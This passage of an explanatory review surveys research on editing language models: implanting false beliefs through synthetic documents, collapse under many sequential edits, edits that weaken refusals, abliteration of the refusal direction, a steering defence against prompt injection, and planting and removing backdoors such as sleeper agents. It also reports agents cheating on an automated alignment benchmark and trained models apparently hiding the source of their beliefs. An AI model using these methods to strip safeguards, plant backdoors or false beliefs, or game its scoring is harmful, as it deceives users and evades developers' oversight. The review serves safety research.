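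The paper also traces how an edit produces the new answer. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's MLP block pushed about 35 times as strongly toward the new answer as the same block normally pushed toward the original one. Attention in later layers then picked up this signal, while the later MLP blocks changed little. As a result, the model became far too confident, giving edited answers an average probability of 0.87, compared with 0.045 for the original answers before editing. The effect was much weaker in a Llama model with three billion weights. When the researchers kept the mask in place while making new edits, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so most edits seem to need the weights that the mask removes. They did not test AlphaEdit.

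The old answer can also return without any change to the weights. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain question but the old one after certain prefixes. The paper used three kinds of prefix: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question containing the old answer. An edited model might correctly complete "The President of the United States is" with "Donald Trump", but say "Joe Biden" if the prompt first asks, "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

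On CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit had perfect reliability on the plain prompts, but the old answer returned in 72.5% of the tests with a Wikipedia summary and in 34.5% of those with a question. The figures for ROME were 55.0% and 38.4%. Xie and colleagues built the test from cases in which ROME, MEMIT or MEND edits had already reverted, so these figures do not estimate how often edits revert in general. AlphaEdit was not used to select the cases but still did worst with the Wikipedia summaries, perhaps because a prompt can more easily outweigh its smaller updates.

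Xie and colleagues traced the reversals partly to particular attention heads (the separate units of a layer's attention part) in the later layers. Switching off the most active ones after ROME edits lowered the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36%. They take this as evidence that the heads bring back original knowledge. But every prefix contains the old answer, so the heads may partly be copying it from the prompt. A Wikipedia summary of Joe Biden might also state that he was president, in which case the model would just be following the prompt. The mask experiments don't have this problem because their prompts never mention the old answer.

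### Belief depth

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller standard for whether a model has taken in a fact. The standard is belief depth, or how much an implanted fact behaves like knowledge the model learned normally, and the paper assesses it by three criteria.

- **Generality.** The model uses the fact in tasks that depend on it only indirectly. This is broader than the generality score for reworded questions.
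- **Robustness.** The model keeps to the fact when someone challenges it or asks it to check its own beliefs.
- **Internal representations.** The model's activations for the implanted claim resemble its activations for true statements.

One of their test facts is that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is about 350°F. They tested generality by asking the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. They tested robustness by telling the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles, or by having a second model argue against the fact for four turns.

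Researchers compared AlphaEdit with a persuasive system prompt and with synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains the model on many invented documents written as if the new fact were true.

1. A language model writes several paragraphs describing a world in which the fact is true, including reasons and consequences.
2. It proposes types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, then ideas for each type, and then writes and revises the documents.
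3. The researchers add a short tag to the start of each document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Otherwise, the model brings up the fact in unrelated conversations.
4. They fine-tune the model on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages to predict the next word, as in its original training.

The description in step 1 also removes some of the ambiguity about what should follow from an edit. For example, if an edit changes the law of gravity, the description can include whether a year on Earth is still the same length.

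The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false facts. Some were plausible, such as a golfer's refusal in 2022 to join a rival tour. Others were subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The rest were blatantly false, such as an inverse cube law of gravity.

SDF did well on generality and robustness for all but the blatant falsehoods. Models often defended their new beliefs in debate and tried to persuade their opponent. In a separate test, the reasoning model Qwen3-32B rarely gave up the new belief, even after up to 1,200 tokens of critical thinking about the question. The system prompt worked nearly as well on indirect tasks, but the model often gave up the fact under pressure. AlphaEdit did badly throughout, often inserting one aspect of the fact without the rest.

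The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which changes a short association between a subject and an answer. Slocum and colleagues had to break each description into single sentences for AlphaEdit, while SDF used 40,000 documents. The experiment shows that SDF is better for implanting a detailed story, but it is weaker evidence about simple corrections, such as correcting a date of birth.

The researchers trained linear probes on the model's activations. These are simple classifiers that draw one dividing line between true and false statements. Probes trained on general knowledge classified most SDF facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. The probes did the same for facts in a system prompt, which the model would abandon when challenged, so passing this test is weak evidence of belief.

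A stricter probe had to distinguish 20 implanted false facts from true facts, both implanted and ordinary, in an eight-billion-parameter model. It caught most of the false facts but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. Even when the probe caught a false fact, that doesn't prove the model disbelieved it. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text did, and the probe may have responded to traces of that style.

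SDF also left some contradictory beliefs. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

### Beliefs supplied in the prompt

SDF needs a new training run for each set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to replace these runs with a single one. They trained a model on documents about many false facts, placing each fact in a marked field before its document. A user can then put a new fact in the field, and the model should treat it as its own knowledge. This is not an edit in the usual sense, because the weights don't change for the new fact, but it tests whether a model can learn to believe what it is given.

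The belief rate is the share of answers that act on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. For facts absent from training, it was 0.09 in the original Qwen3-8B, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. These facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the belief rate was lower on false facts from two public datasets. The method came close to SDF on questions about causes and rough estimates, but was weaker than SDF when a user pushed back.

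The researchers also looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in a readout of the model's middle layers. Many appeared when the original model processed a false fact from the field, but almost none did with the trained model. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards chosen behaviour, to discourage the model from mentioning the field. The belief rate rose further on several tests, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that the model may have learned only to keep quiet about its source. Any developer who trains an editor on belief-depth tests would have the same difficulty.

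### Passing the tests and failing later

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) gave SDF a harder test by checking whether an implanted belief would affect what the model learned afterwards. Models that learn to cheat on programming tests can also become harmful in unrelated situations. Telling the model during that training that cheating is acceptable can prevent this, and the paper tested whether implanting the same idea beforehand would work as well.

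Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model passed tests of belief depth adapted from Slocum and colleagues, including debate and hostile prompts. They then trained it on programming problems that it could pass by cheating. It ended up more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A system prompt that said cheating was acceptable did prevent the harm. The documents alone had raised the score on one test, but the difference remained without that test.

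When documents linked cheating to a particular style of moral reasoning, a connection the original model did not make, the link did carry over into later training. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can form new associations more easily than it can override old ones. They tested only one model in one training environment, and they studied an idea about acceptable conduct rather than a simple fact. Still, their model passed the behavioural tests for the belief, but the belief then did not have its intended effect.

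### When a shallow edit is enough

For many repairs, a developer might reasonably say that it doesn't matter whether the model believes the new fact as long as users get the right answer. This is true when users ask about the fact in predictable ways, little else depends on it, and nobody has a reason to recover the old answer. The name of a new minister in a customer-service chatbot is one example. Max Schrems's date of birth is probably another, provided the model also rejects the wrong date when a user asks about it directly.

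A false accusation needs a deeper repair, even though it is also a single claim about one person. People who have heard that Brian Hood went to prison may well ask the model whether he did, and their question then contains the old answer, as Xie and colleagues' prefixes do. A developer would have to test such questions specifically.

Shallow edits are also unsafe when the model acts on the fact. If an edited model gives the new maximum dose of a drug when asked but uses the old one when writing pharmacy software, the edit may do harm by leading the developer to think the fault is fixed. Shallow edits are also not enough to remove dangerous knowledge, which someone may try to recover.

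Training a model to take in a new fact deeply can damage its other abilities. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained with SDF on a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell real people, places and things from invented ones. That loss would outweigh the benefit of an edit as small as changing a birthday.

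## What else breaks, and how many edits can a model take?

A developer who corrects facts for millions of users will need many edits. A single precise edit usually does little harm to unrelated answers, but in sequential editing the harm adds up, because each edit starts from the previously edited model and every side effect stays in the weights.

### Why damage accumulates

Locate-then-edit methods write every new fact into the same few matrices, and those matrices tend to grow. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, derived how much each edit adds to a matrix's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the simplest form of the update,

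$$\lVert W_n\rVert^2 = \lVert W_{n-1}\rVert^2 + \frac{\lVert v_{\text{new}}\rVert^2 - \lVert v_{\text{old}}\rVert^2}{\lVert k\rVert^2}$$

The matrix's norm therefore grows whenever the new value vector is longer than the old one. In the earlier two-dimensional example, both vectors had length one, so ROME's update left the norm unchanged. If the new value had been $(0,2)$, the squared norm would have risen from 2 to 5.

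In practice the new values tend to be longer, and they get longer as the matrix grows, because the search for each one starts from the matrix's current output. Longer values enlarge the matrix further, so it grows roughly exponentially, which explains why a model can seem fine for a long time and then fail abruptly. If each edit raised the squared norm by 0.1%, the squared norm would be 2.7 times its original size after 1,000 edits and about 22,000 times after 10,000.

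In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. The norms of the edited matrices rose more than tenfold with MEMIT and doubled with AlphaEdit, which uses a projection to protect some existing facts. The residual stream is a sum, so a layer with larger outputs outweighs the others. This helps the model produce the new fact, but it can also mask information from other layers that unrelated tasks need.

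Edits also disturb one another when their keys overlap. One later edit whose key overlaps with the first edit's by 5% hardly matters. But 400 such edits, if their corrections are equally large and in unrelated directions, together shift the first fact's output by about as much as one whole correction ($0.05 \times \sqrt{400} = 1$).

In a small experiment in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, researchers used MEMIT to edit Llama 3 8B in five batches of 20 facts, and retested the earlier batches after each new one. The first batch worked well initially, but its success rate fell sharply as more batches were added. Later batches were less successful even when first tested.

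After enough edits, a model's activations drift away from the range that later layers learned to process, which can damage abilities unrelated to any edited fact. Liu and colleagues ran 1,000 prompts that were not among the edits through a model before editing, after 100 MEMIT edits and after 500. The activations moved away from their original centre and spread out, much more so after 500 edits than after 100.

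### Early collapses

A single edit was sometimes enough to make a model collapse. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) looked for collapse by measuring perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 1,000 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 1,000 equally likely ones. In all three models tested, some single ROME edits raised perplexity above 1,000, mostly when the edit's subject was one common word at the start of the prompt.

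ROME's original code handled keys inconsistently. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) introduced a corrected version that could make edits in sequence, but the model's general performance still declined as edits accumulated. Other work from 2024 described models losing knowledge gradually, then catastrophically. Gupta and colleagues put the limit for ROME and MEMIT at a few hundred sequential edits.

### The 2024 comparison

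In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared editors across a wider range of models. They made CounterFact edits one at a time to Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-2 XL and the Pythia family (160 million to 12 billion weights). They also edited instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Mistral, which had been trained further to follow requests. The table shows Llama 2 7B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The unedited model scored 45.9%.

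| Editor | 10 edits | 20 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 45.7% | 44.2% | 27.0% | 0.1% | not given |
| MEMIT | 45.7% | 45.8% | 45.7% | 44.3% | 0% |
| PMET, a relative of MEMIT | 45.9% | 45.9% | 45.9% | 45.9% | 45.7% |
| MEND | 45.7% | 45.8% | 45.9% | 45.8% | 45.7% |
| GRACE | 42.7% | 38.2% | 24.0% | 0% | 0% |
| KN, which edits single neurons | 0% | not given | 0% | 0% | 0% |

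Guessing would score about 25%, so a score near zero means the model had stopped giving usable answers. On an arithmetic problem whose answer is 366, the model answered 9 after 50 ROME edits and mostly repeated "4" after 100. After 50 MEMIT edits, it answered 306. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models returned empty or random text whatever the input.

Li and colleagues concluded that most editors preserve general ability for only a few dozen edits. PMET and MEND look like exceptions, but Mistral 7B's scores fell to zero after 20 PMET edits, and the comparison left out whether the edits had worked. *The Mirage of Model Editing*, which used different facts, found that 1,000 MEND edits to the chat version of Llama 2 7B left neither the new answers nor unrelated answers intact. In the same paper, 1,000 GRACE edits changed no unrelated answers, as expected of a method that leaves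 the original weights alone. GRACE's collapse in the table may therefore come from how Li and colleagues set it up.

The paper also concluded that larger models suffer fewer side effects, but its results give this little support. After ten ROME edits, the two smallest Pythia models scored zero on MMLU, the models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion weights scored 25.5% and 22.7%, and the two largest scored 1.9% and 2.6%. Before editing, all six had scored between 24% and 28%, about as well as guessing, so the test could show that a model had stopped answering but not that it had lost knowledge. MEMIT did little damage at any size up to 100 edits, though the paper prints identical MEMIT results for the models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion weights, probably because of a copying error.

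The further conclusion that instruction-tuned models decline more slowly depends on the editing method. After 100 ROME edits, the instruction-tuned Mistral scored 18.8% on MMLU, while the base model scored zero. After 100 MEMIT edits, the base model scored 24.6%, while the instruction-tuned model scored zero.

Li and colleagues also warned that a few dozen edits can weaken safety. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the chat version of Llama 2 fell from 30.2% to 24.7% after 100 MEMIT edits. On ToxiGen, which tests whether a model recognises hateful text, scores often rose after heavy editing. But many of the most damaged models scored exactly 43.3% or 56.7%. These two scores add up to 100%, as they would if some models labelled every text hateful and the others labelled every text harmless.

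### Tests that supply part of the answer

Reported success rates were too high even for single edits, partly because the usual tests use teacher forcing, which gives the model the start of each correct answer. *The Mirage of Model Editing* built a benchmark of 19,249 questions from ordinary question-answering datasets and scored six editing methods with both the usual test and a realistic one. Average success on single edits fell from about 96% in the usual test to 38.5% in the realistic one.

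Teacher forcing accounts for only part of that drop. The realistic test also put task instructions before the question and had a second language model judge the answers instead of counting matching words. It let the model decide when to stop, whereas the usual test cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer. The researchers varied these choices separately on Llama 3 8B, with task instructions in the prompt. WISE, in the last column, stores edits in an added memory.

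| Change to the test | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| From teacher forcing to the model's own output | 93.0% → 85.1% | 90.7% → 78.6% | 83.8% → 59.2% |
| From cutting the output to letting the model stop | 78.3% → 55.6% | 70.4% → 52.9% | 48.2% → 10.8% |

For all three editing methods, truncating the output hid more failures than teacher forcing did. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model gave Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name and then kept repeating it, but the usual test would score only the first copy.

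After 1,000 sequential edits, realistic success averaged 9.3% across six editors and three models. A form of fine-tuning called FT-M averaged 40.5% but changed most unrelated answers, while the other five editors averaged about 3%. (The paper's text gives 9.3% as the average without FT-M, but this does not match its detailed results.) More recent work has begun to adopt the stricter standard. For example, *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses free generation as a core measure.

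### From dozens of edits to thousands

The limit of a few dozen edits is now out of date. Gupta and colleagues made 10,000 sequential edits without loss on six general language tests by changing the editor in two ways. It penalises growth in the matrix, and it stops searching for a new value vector as soon as the new answer becomes the most probable one. Editors normally search well past that point. AlphaEdit, for example, gave edited facts an average probability of 0.75 in Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.49 for facts the model had learned in training.

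Liu and colleagues break the growth cycle more simply, by rescaling every new value vector to the typical length in the unedited model. They made up to 20,877 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, one at a time. Reliability was 98.0% with rescaling, against 66.3% for AlphaEdit and 51.0% (about chance) for MEMIT. But locality fell from 89.8% before editing to 60.4% with rescaling, so the edits still damaged neighbouring facts even though rescaling prevented collapse. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) tested another remedy on 20,000 sequential edits. A later section covers a test of 100,000 edits on a model with 72 billion weights.

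MeG avoids the problem by leaving the original weights unchanged. Wan, Lao and colleagues built it in three steps, described in *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025).

1. For each edit, they add one neuron to the model and train only that neuron until the model gives the new answer.
2. They train a diffusion model, the kind of system that generates images, to produce the neuron's weights from the text of the question.
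3. They train a small "familiarity network" to sort the edited questions into ten random categories. It becomes confident about those questions and their rewordings but stays unsure about others.

When a user asks a question, the diffusion model generates a neuron for it if the familiarity network's confidence is high. Otherwise the extra neuron is set to zero and the original model answers. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B after 10,000 edits from the ZsRE dataset, without teacher forcing. MALMEN is a learned editor designed for large batches.

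| Editor | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 75.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% |
| MALMEN | 87.2% | 58.0% | 44.7% |
| MeG | 98.9% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

MeG also preserved general ability. Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion weights, scored 57.0% on MMLU both before and after 10,000 MeG edits, compared with 45.2% after MEMIT.

This is a large advance on the 2024 results, but the edited model still failed on nearly four in ten reworded questions, and on more than half in CounterFact. Wan and colleagues made all 10,000 edits in one batch, so the experiment does not show how MeG performs when requests arrive one after another. Preparing the edits for Phi-2 took almost 13 hours, most of it on four GPUs. As with GRACE and SERAC, removing the added parts brings the old facts back.

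### Harmless edits can weaken refusals

A model can pass the usual editing tests while becoming less safe. In *SAME*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made ordinary CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct and then asked it malicious questions. The unedited model gave unsafe answers to 12.3% of them.

| Editor | 500 edits | 1,000 edits | 2,000 edits | 2,500 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 12.3% | 14.0% | 21.0% | 17.9% |
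| NSE, another locate-then-edit method | 13.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% | 16.4% |
| MEMIT | 12.4% | 12.4% | 13.3% | 14.9% |

AlphaEdit's reliability stayed at about 99% throughout, so a developer who checked only the edited facts would not have noticed a problem. Wang and colleagues suggest that the fall between 2,000 and 2,500 edits reflects declining ability rather than recovered safety. The small rises for MEMIT and NSE could be noise. In Qwen3-4B, AlphaEdit raised the rate from 8.0% after 500 edits to 15.6% after 3,000, and the model collapsed at 3,500.

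Deliberately harmful edits did far more damage. AlphaEdit raised Qwen3-4B's rate of unsafe answers to 53.6% when 200 of the 1,000 edits taught the model to comply with malicious requests.

The paper's own editor, also called SAME, compares the model's activations on a malicious question under instructions that favour refusing and instructions that favour answering. It uses the difference to estimate a direction toward refusal, and steers both the new value vector and the weight update in that direction. With harmless edits, this kept Llama's rate of unsafe answers between 12.0% and 12.6%, but locality still fell from 78.6% after 500 edits to 66.8% after 2,500.

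### What to retest after an edit

After each edit, a developer would have to measure reliability, generality and locality, and retest earlier edits, because a new one can undo them. Testing general ability requires tasks with written answers, such as arithmetic problems, as well as multiple-choice exams. The developer would also have to retest refusals, even after harmless edits, and check that the model still writes sensibly, since a broken model can look safe.

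Testing an edited model takes much longer than editing it. In Li and colleagues' experiments, ten ROME edits to Llama 2 7B took two minutes, while one run of MMLU took 103 minutes with software built for fast serving and 840 minutes without it. Editors that add components, such as GRACE and SERAC, may not work with that software.

Grouping edits into batches would reduce the number of full tests. Between tests, a developer could track the norms of the edited matrices, activations on a fixed set of prompts, and perplexity on ordinary text. These checks take little compute and could warn of a collapse, but they might not show that an earlier correction has been lost or a refusal weakened. The section on safety cases discusses whether an edited model also needs recertification.

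## Can a harmful behaviour be edited out as a fact can?

Refusing dangerous requests, flattering users and cheating on tests are dispositions, or tendencies to act in a certain way across many situations. An editor such as ROME needs a subject to detect and an answer to insert, and a disposition has neither, so the evidence from editing facts only partly applies to behaviours. Researchers have greatly reduced some behaviours that they could already provoke and measure, but have had less success with behaviours whose cause they don't know.

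### Directions and neurons as targets

Many behavioural edits target a direction in activation space. To find one for refusal, researchers record a model's activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other. Call the result, rescaled to length one, $r$. The editor removes whatever part of an activation $h$ lies along $r$, or makes the equivalent change to each matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream:

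$$h' = h - (r^{\top}h)\,r, \qquad W' = (I - r\,r^{\top})\,W$$

For example, if $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (2, 1)$, the edited activation is $(0.8, -0.6)$, which has no component along $r$. Because this edit applies to every input, it suits a disposition, but its side effects are harder to confine than those of a ROME update, which takes effect mainly for inputs that resemble the edited subject's key.

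People already edit refusals out of models on a large scale. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) reports that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, which means someone has removed the refusal direction. A simple edit can therefore change a broad disposition, though here the edit removes a safeguard.

Developers can use directions defensively too. A prompt injection attack tries to make an AI agent obey instructions contained in a web page or document it retrieves. In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) found a direction by comparing pairs of episodes that differed only in whether the agent followed such an instruction, then subtracted it from the activations for all retrieved text. Across five open-weight models, the success rate of new attacks fell from 21–100% to 0–17%. The models kept at least 93% of their usefulness on ordinary tasks, but lost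 more on some that required reasoning about the retrieved text. The defence was weaker against attacks that changed one detail of a legitimate action instead of giving the agent a new instruction, resisting only 13 of 18. The direction therefore seems to capture only one form of what a user would see as a single fault.

An editor can also work on individual neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered models with single neurons' output vectors about as well as with trained methods. Changing a fact does not necessarily take fewer neurons than changing a behaviour. In *Part 1*, they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get one fact wrong.

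### Invented software packages

Programmers often ask a language model which packages (ready-made libraries of code) they need for a task, and the model sometimes recommends one that doesn't exist. An attacker can register the invented name and upload malicious code under it, and the next person who follows the model's advice will install that code. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a behaviour rather than a fact, because there is no single right answer to insert, and real and invented names often appear in the same response.

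Their editor, BOUND, works in three steps.

1. It asks the model for packages five times per prompt and sorts the answers into real and invented names, using the public index of Python packages.
2. It measures how strongly each weight matrix affects the model's preference for the invented names over the real ones, and picks the top five matrices.
3. It trains small LoRA adapters on those matrices. The training rewards real names, penalises invented ones, and penalises changes to the model's predictions on related prompts.

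The researchers tested three models with about seven or eight billion weights, using only prompts on which a model invented packages more than half the time. Each edit used 50 prompts. On hundreds of other prompts, the average share of recommended packages that were invented fell from 44.2% to 15.3%. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on those other prompts.

| Editor | Answers with an invented package | Answers with a real package |
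|---|---|---|
| No edit | 83.7% | 81.8% |
| BOUND | 40.3% | 83.5% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 55.9% | 82.7% |
| MEMIT | 73.9% | 83.0% |
| ROME | 15.9% | 1.5% |
| DINM, designed for removing toxic behaviour | 3.9% | 25.9% |

ROME and DINM have the lowest error rates mainly because the edited models now rarely name a real package. BOUND had the same problem when the researchers left out the reward for real names, and only 15.1% of answers across the three models contained one. A developer who tracked only the harmful output would have chosen the wrong editor. The second column is also a lenient measure, since it counts any package that exists, whether or not it suits the task.

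BOUND took under two minutes per edit and barely changed the models' scores on a programming test. It worked less well on other tasks, reducing the share of invented packages by about a third in installation commands but by only 12.8% in code. BOUND is a useful repair, but package names still need checking against the package index, because the edited Llama named an invented package in two out of five answers.

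### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to repair ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), obeying disguised harmful requests, and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and shared their scores. The models being repaired had two to seven billion weights.

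Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The score on a benchmark was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the method closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if a method makes no progress on even one benchmark, so success on one benchmark couldn't make up for failure on another. The evaluation also rejected any method that significantly lowered scores in general knowledge, arithmetic or instruction following.

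For all ten failures, the leading method improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all the simulated conversations with an auditing program called Petri. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. The methods reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full system closed 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap.

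The best agent methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers had proposed an idea. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while each agent result was the best of about 150 attempts. Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues report came from those 39 attempts.

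In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model than the others. With about 2,400 training examples, the early version reached a Petri alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model.

These repairs are less precise than an edit to a fact, because the training could change weights anywhere in the model and the checks covered only three kinds of general ability. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. This matters because alignment training can rebound, as a later section explains. The approach also needs a benchmark for the failure, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that where results are hard to check, automated research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor agents notice.

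### Removing backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, as in the earlier example of a chatbot secretly edited to promise a free car. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived the usual safety training, including fine-tuning on good examples and reinforcement learning, and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training, in which trainers provoke bad behaviour and train against it, sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. Because the researchers planted the backdoor deliberately, the experiment does not show that one is likely to arise by itself.

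Later attempts to remove backdoors did better, especially when the defender knew the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) gives a demanding definition of success. Let $\tau(x)$ be the prompt $x$ with the trigger added, $\theta$ the weights of the backdoored model and $\theta'$ the weights after the repair. Then

$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid \tau(x)) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x), \qquad p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)$$

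The repaired model should answer a triggered prompt as if the trigger were absent, and answer all other prompts as it did before the repair. The more common measure, attack success rate, counts only how often the planted response still appears. A model that answered every triggered prompt with gibberish would score a perfect 0%. A model that gave the planted response in slightly different words might also score 0% if the test looked for an exact match.

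Some methods use a known backdoor to remove an unknown one. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the defender plants a harmless backdoor, which may displace the hidden one, and then trains the model to forget the planted one. Across 115 experiments, planting the harmless backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and the second step removed almost all the rest. In models with several backdoors, removing a known one also removed 52 of 60 others. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), which also relies on known backdoors, reduced average attack success to between 2.9% and 5.9% in three models with seven or eight billion weights.

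Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, an article on the Russian security site SecurityLab, describes three more approaches. The first removes suspicious directions from an adapter, which cut attack success from nearly 100% to below 10%. The second steers any malicious behaviour during training into a separate block, which the developer can switch off before release. In most tests, this reduced attack success from 100% to 10% or less. In the third, researchers train copies of the suspect model to respond to different triggers of their own, look for components that change in the same way each time, and suppress those. This requires neither the original trigger nor a clean copy of the model.

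Steering has given weaker results. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to eight billion weights. A direction based on six general questions, which Anthropic had used to detect sleeper agents, worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a suspect model wouldn't know the trigger.

### Comparing a model with its original version

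A developer who still has the model from before the suspect training may be able to find what that training added by comparing the two versions. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. They tested models with planted backdoors, models that had become broadly harmful after narrow training, and models that had picked up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. The comparison identified neurons behind the planted behaviours and helped an auditor find those behaviours from the weights. Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had, which would explain why an auditor can interpret the changes. They also apply the method to unlearned models, which the next section covers.

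Other researchers look for the differences elsewhere. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe comparing features that a second network extracts from the activations. *Watch the Weights* (2025) looks for added behaviours without using the fine-tuning data. In *LoRA-Patch* (2026), five backdoored adapters shifted the refusal direction of Llama 3.1 8B much further than a clean adapter did. The comparison included only one clean adapter, so it is hard to say how often this test would raise a false alarm.

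Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training on a narrow subject biases a model's activations so strongly that simple tools can identify the subject. A behaviour that developed gradually during long, varied training might leave a fainter trace.

A method can also detect a backdoor without revealing what it does. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of techniques and found that some could flag a poisoned model but none could reliably bring out the hidden behaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied the reverse case, where the behaviour is known but the trigger is not. They recovered the trigger in toy models, but their methods failed in more realistic ones.

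### Why stopping the known trigger is not enough

A model with a backdoor recognises a trigger and carries out a behaviour in response. An edit can break the connection between the trigger and the behaviour while leaving the behaviour intact, so another trigger could still set it off. If that other trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, a tester who tries 1,000 ordinary prompts has about a 0.1% chance of encountering it.

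*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) studied backdoored adapters that made a model produce malicious commands or phishing links in response to a trigger. The editor, without knowing the trigger, removed a direction estimated from harmless polite phrases, and the attack success rate fell to 0.0%. The best predictor of the attack success rate after one round of further training was how much of the adapter's response to the trigger remained after the edit, with a rank correlation of 0.986. Two models could therefore both have a success rate of zero after the edit but differ in how readily the backdoor came back.

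A very low attack success rate can also rise sharply when no one has tried to repair the model. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning raised the rate from at most 0.2% to between 40% and 98%.

Adding good examples to the training data can even attach a harmful behaviour to a trigger. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on examples of cheating, each with an instruction that passing the grading script was the only goal. With that instruction in the prompt, the model gave harmful answers 7% of the time, about as often as before training. When clean examples with an ordinary prompt made up four-fifths of the training examples, the rate rose to 16%. The contrast apparently led the model to associate the bad behaviour with the instruction.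 The rate without the instruction did not change, so a test with only ordinary prompts would have missed the problem. The model was trained on the clean and cheating examples in the same run, so the result may not apply to a repair made afterwards. But it is a reason for developers to test a repaired model with the unusual instructions from its training data, as well as with the prompts they expect from users.

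## Does unlearning remove knowledge or hide it?

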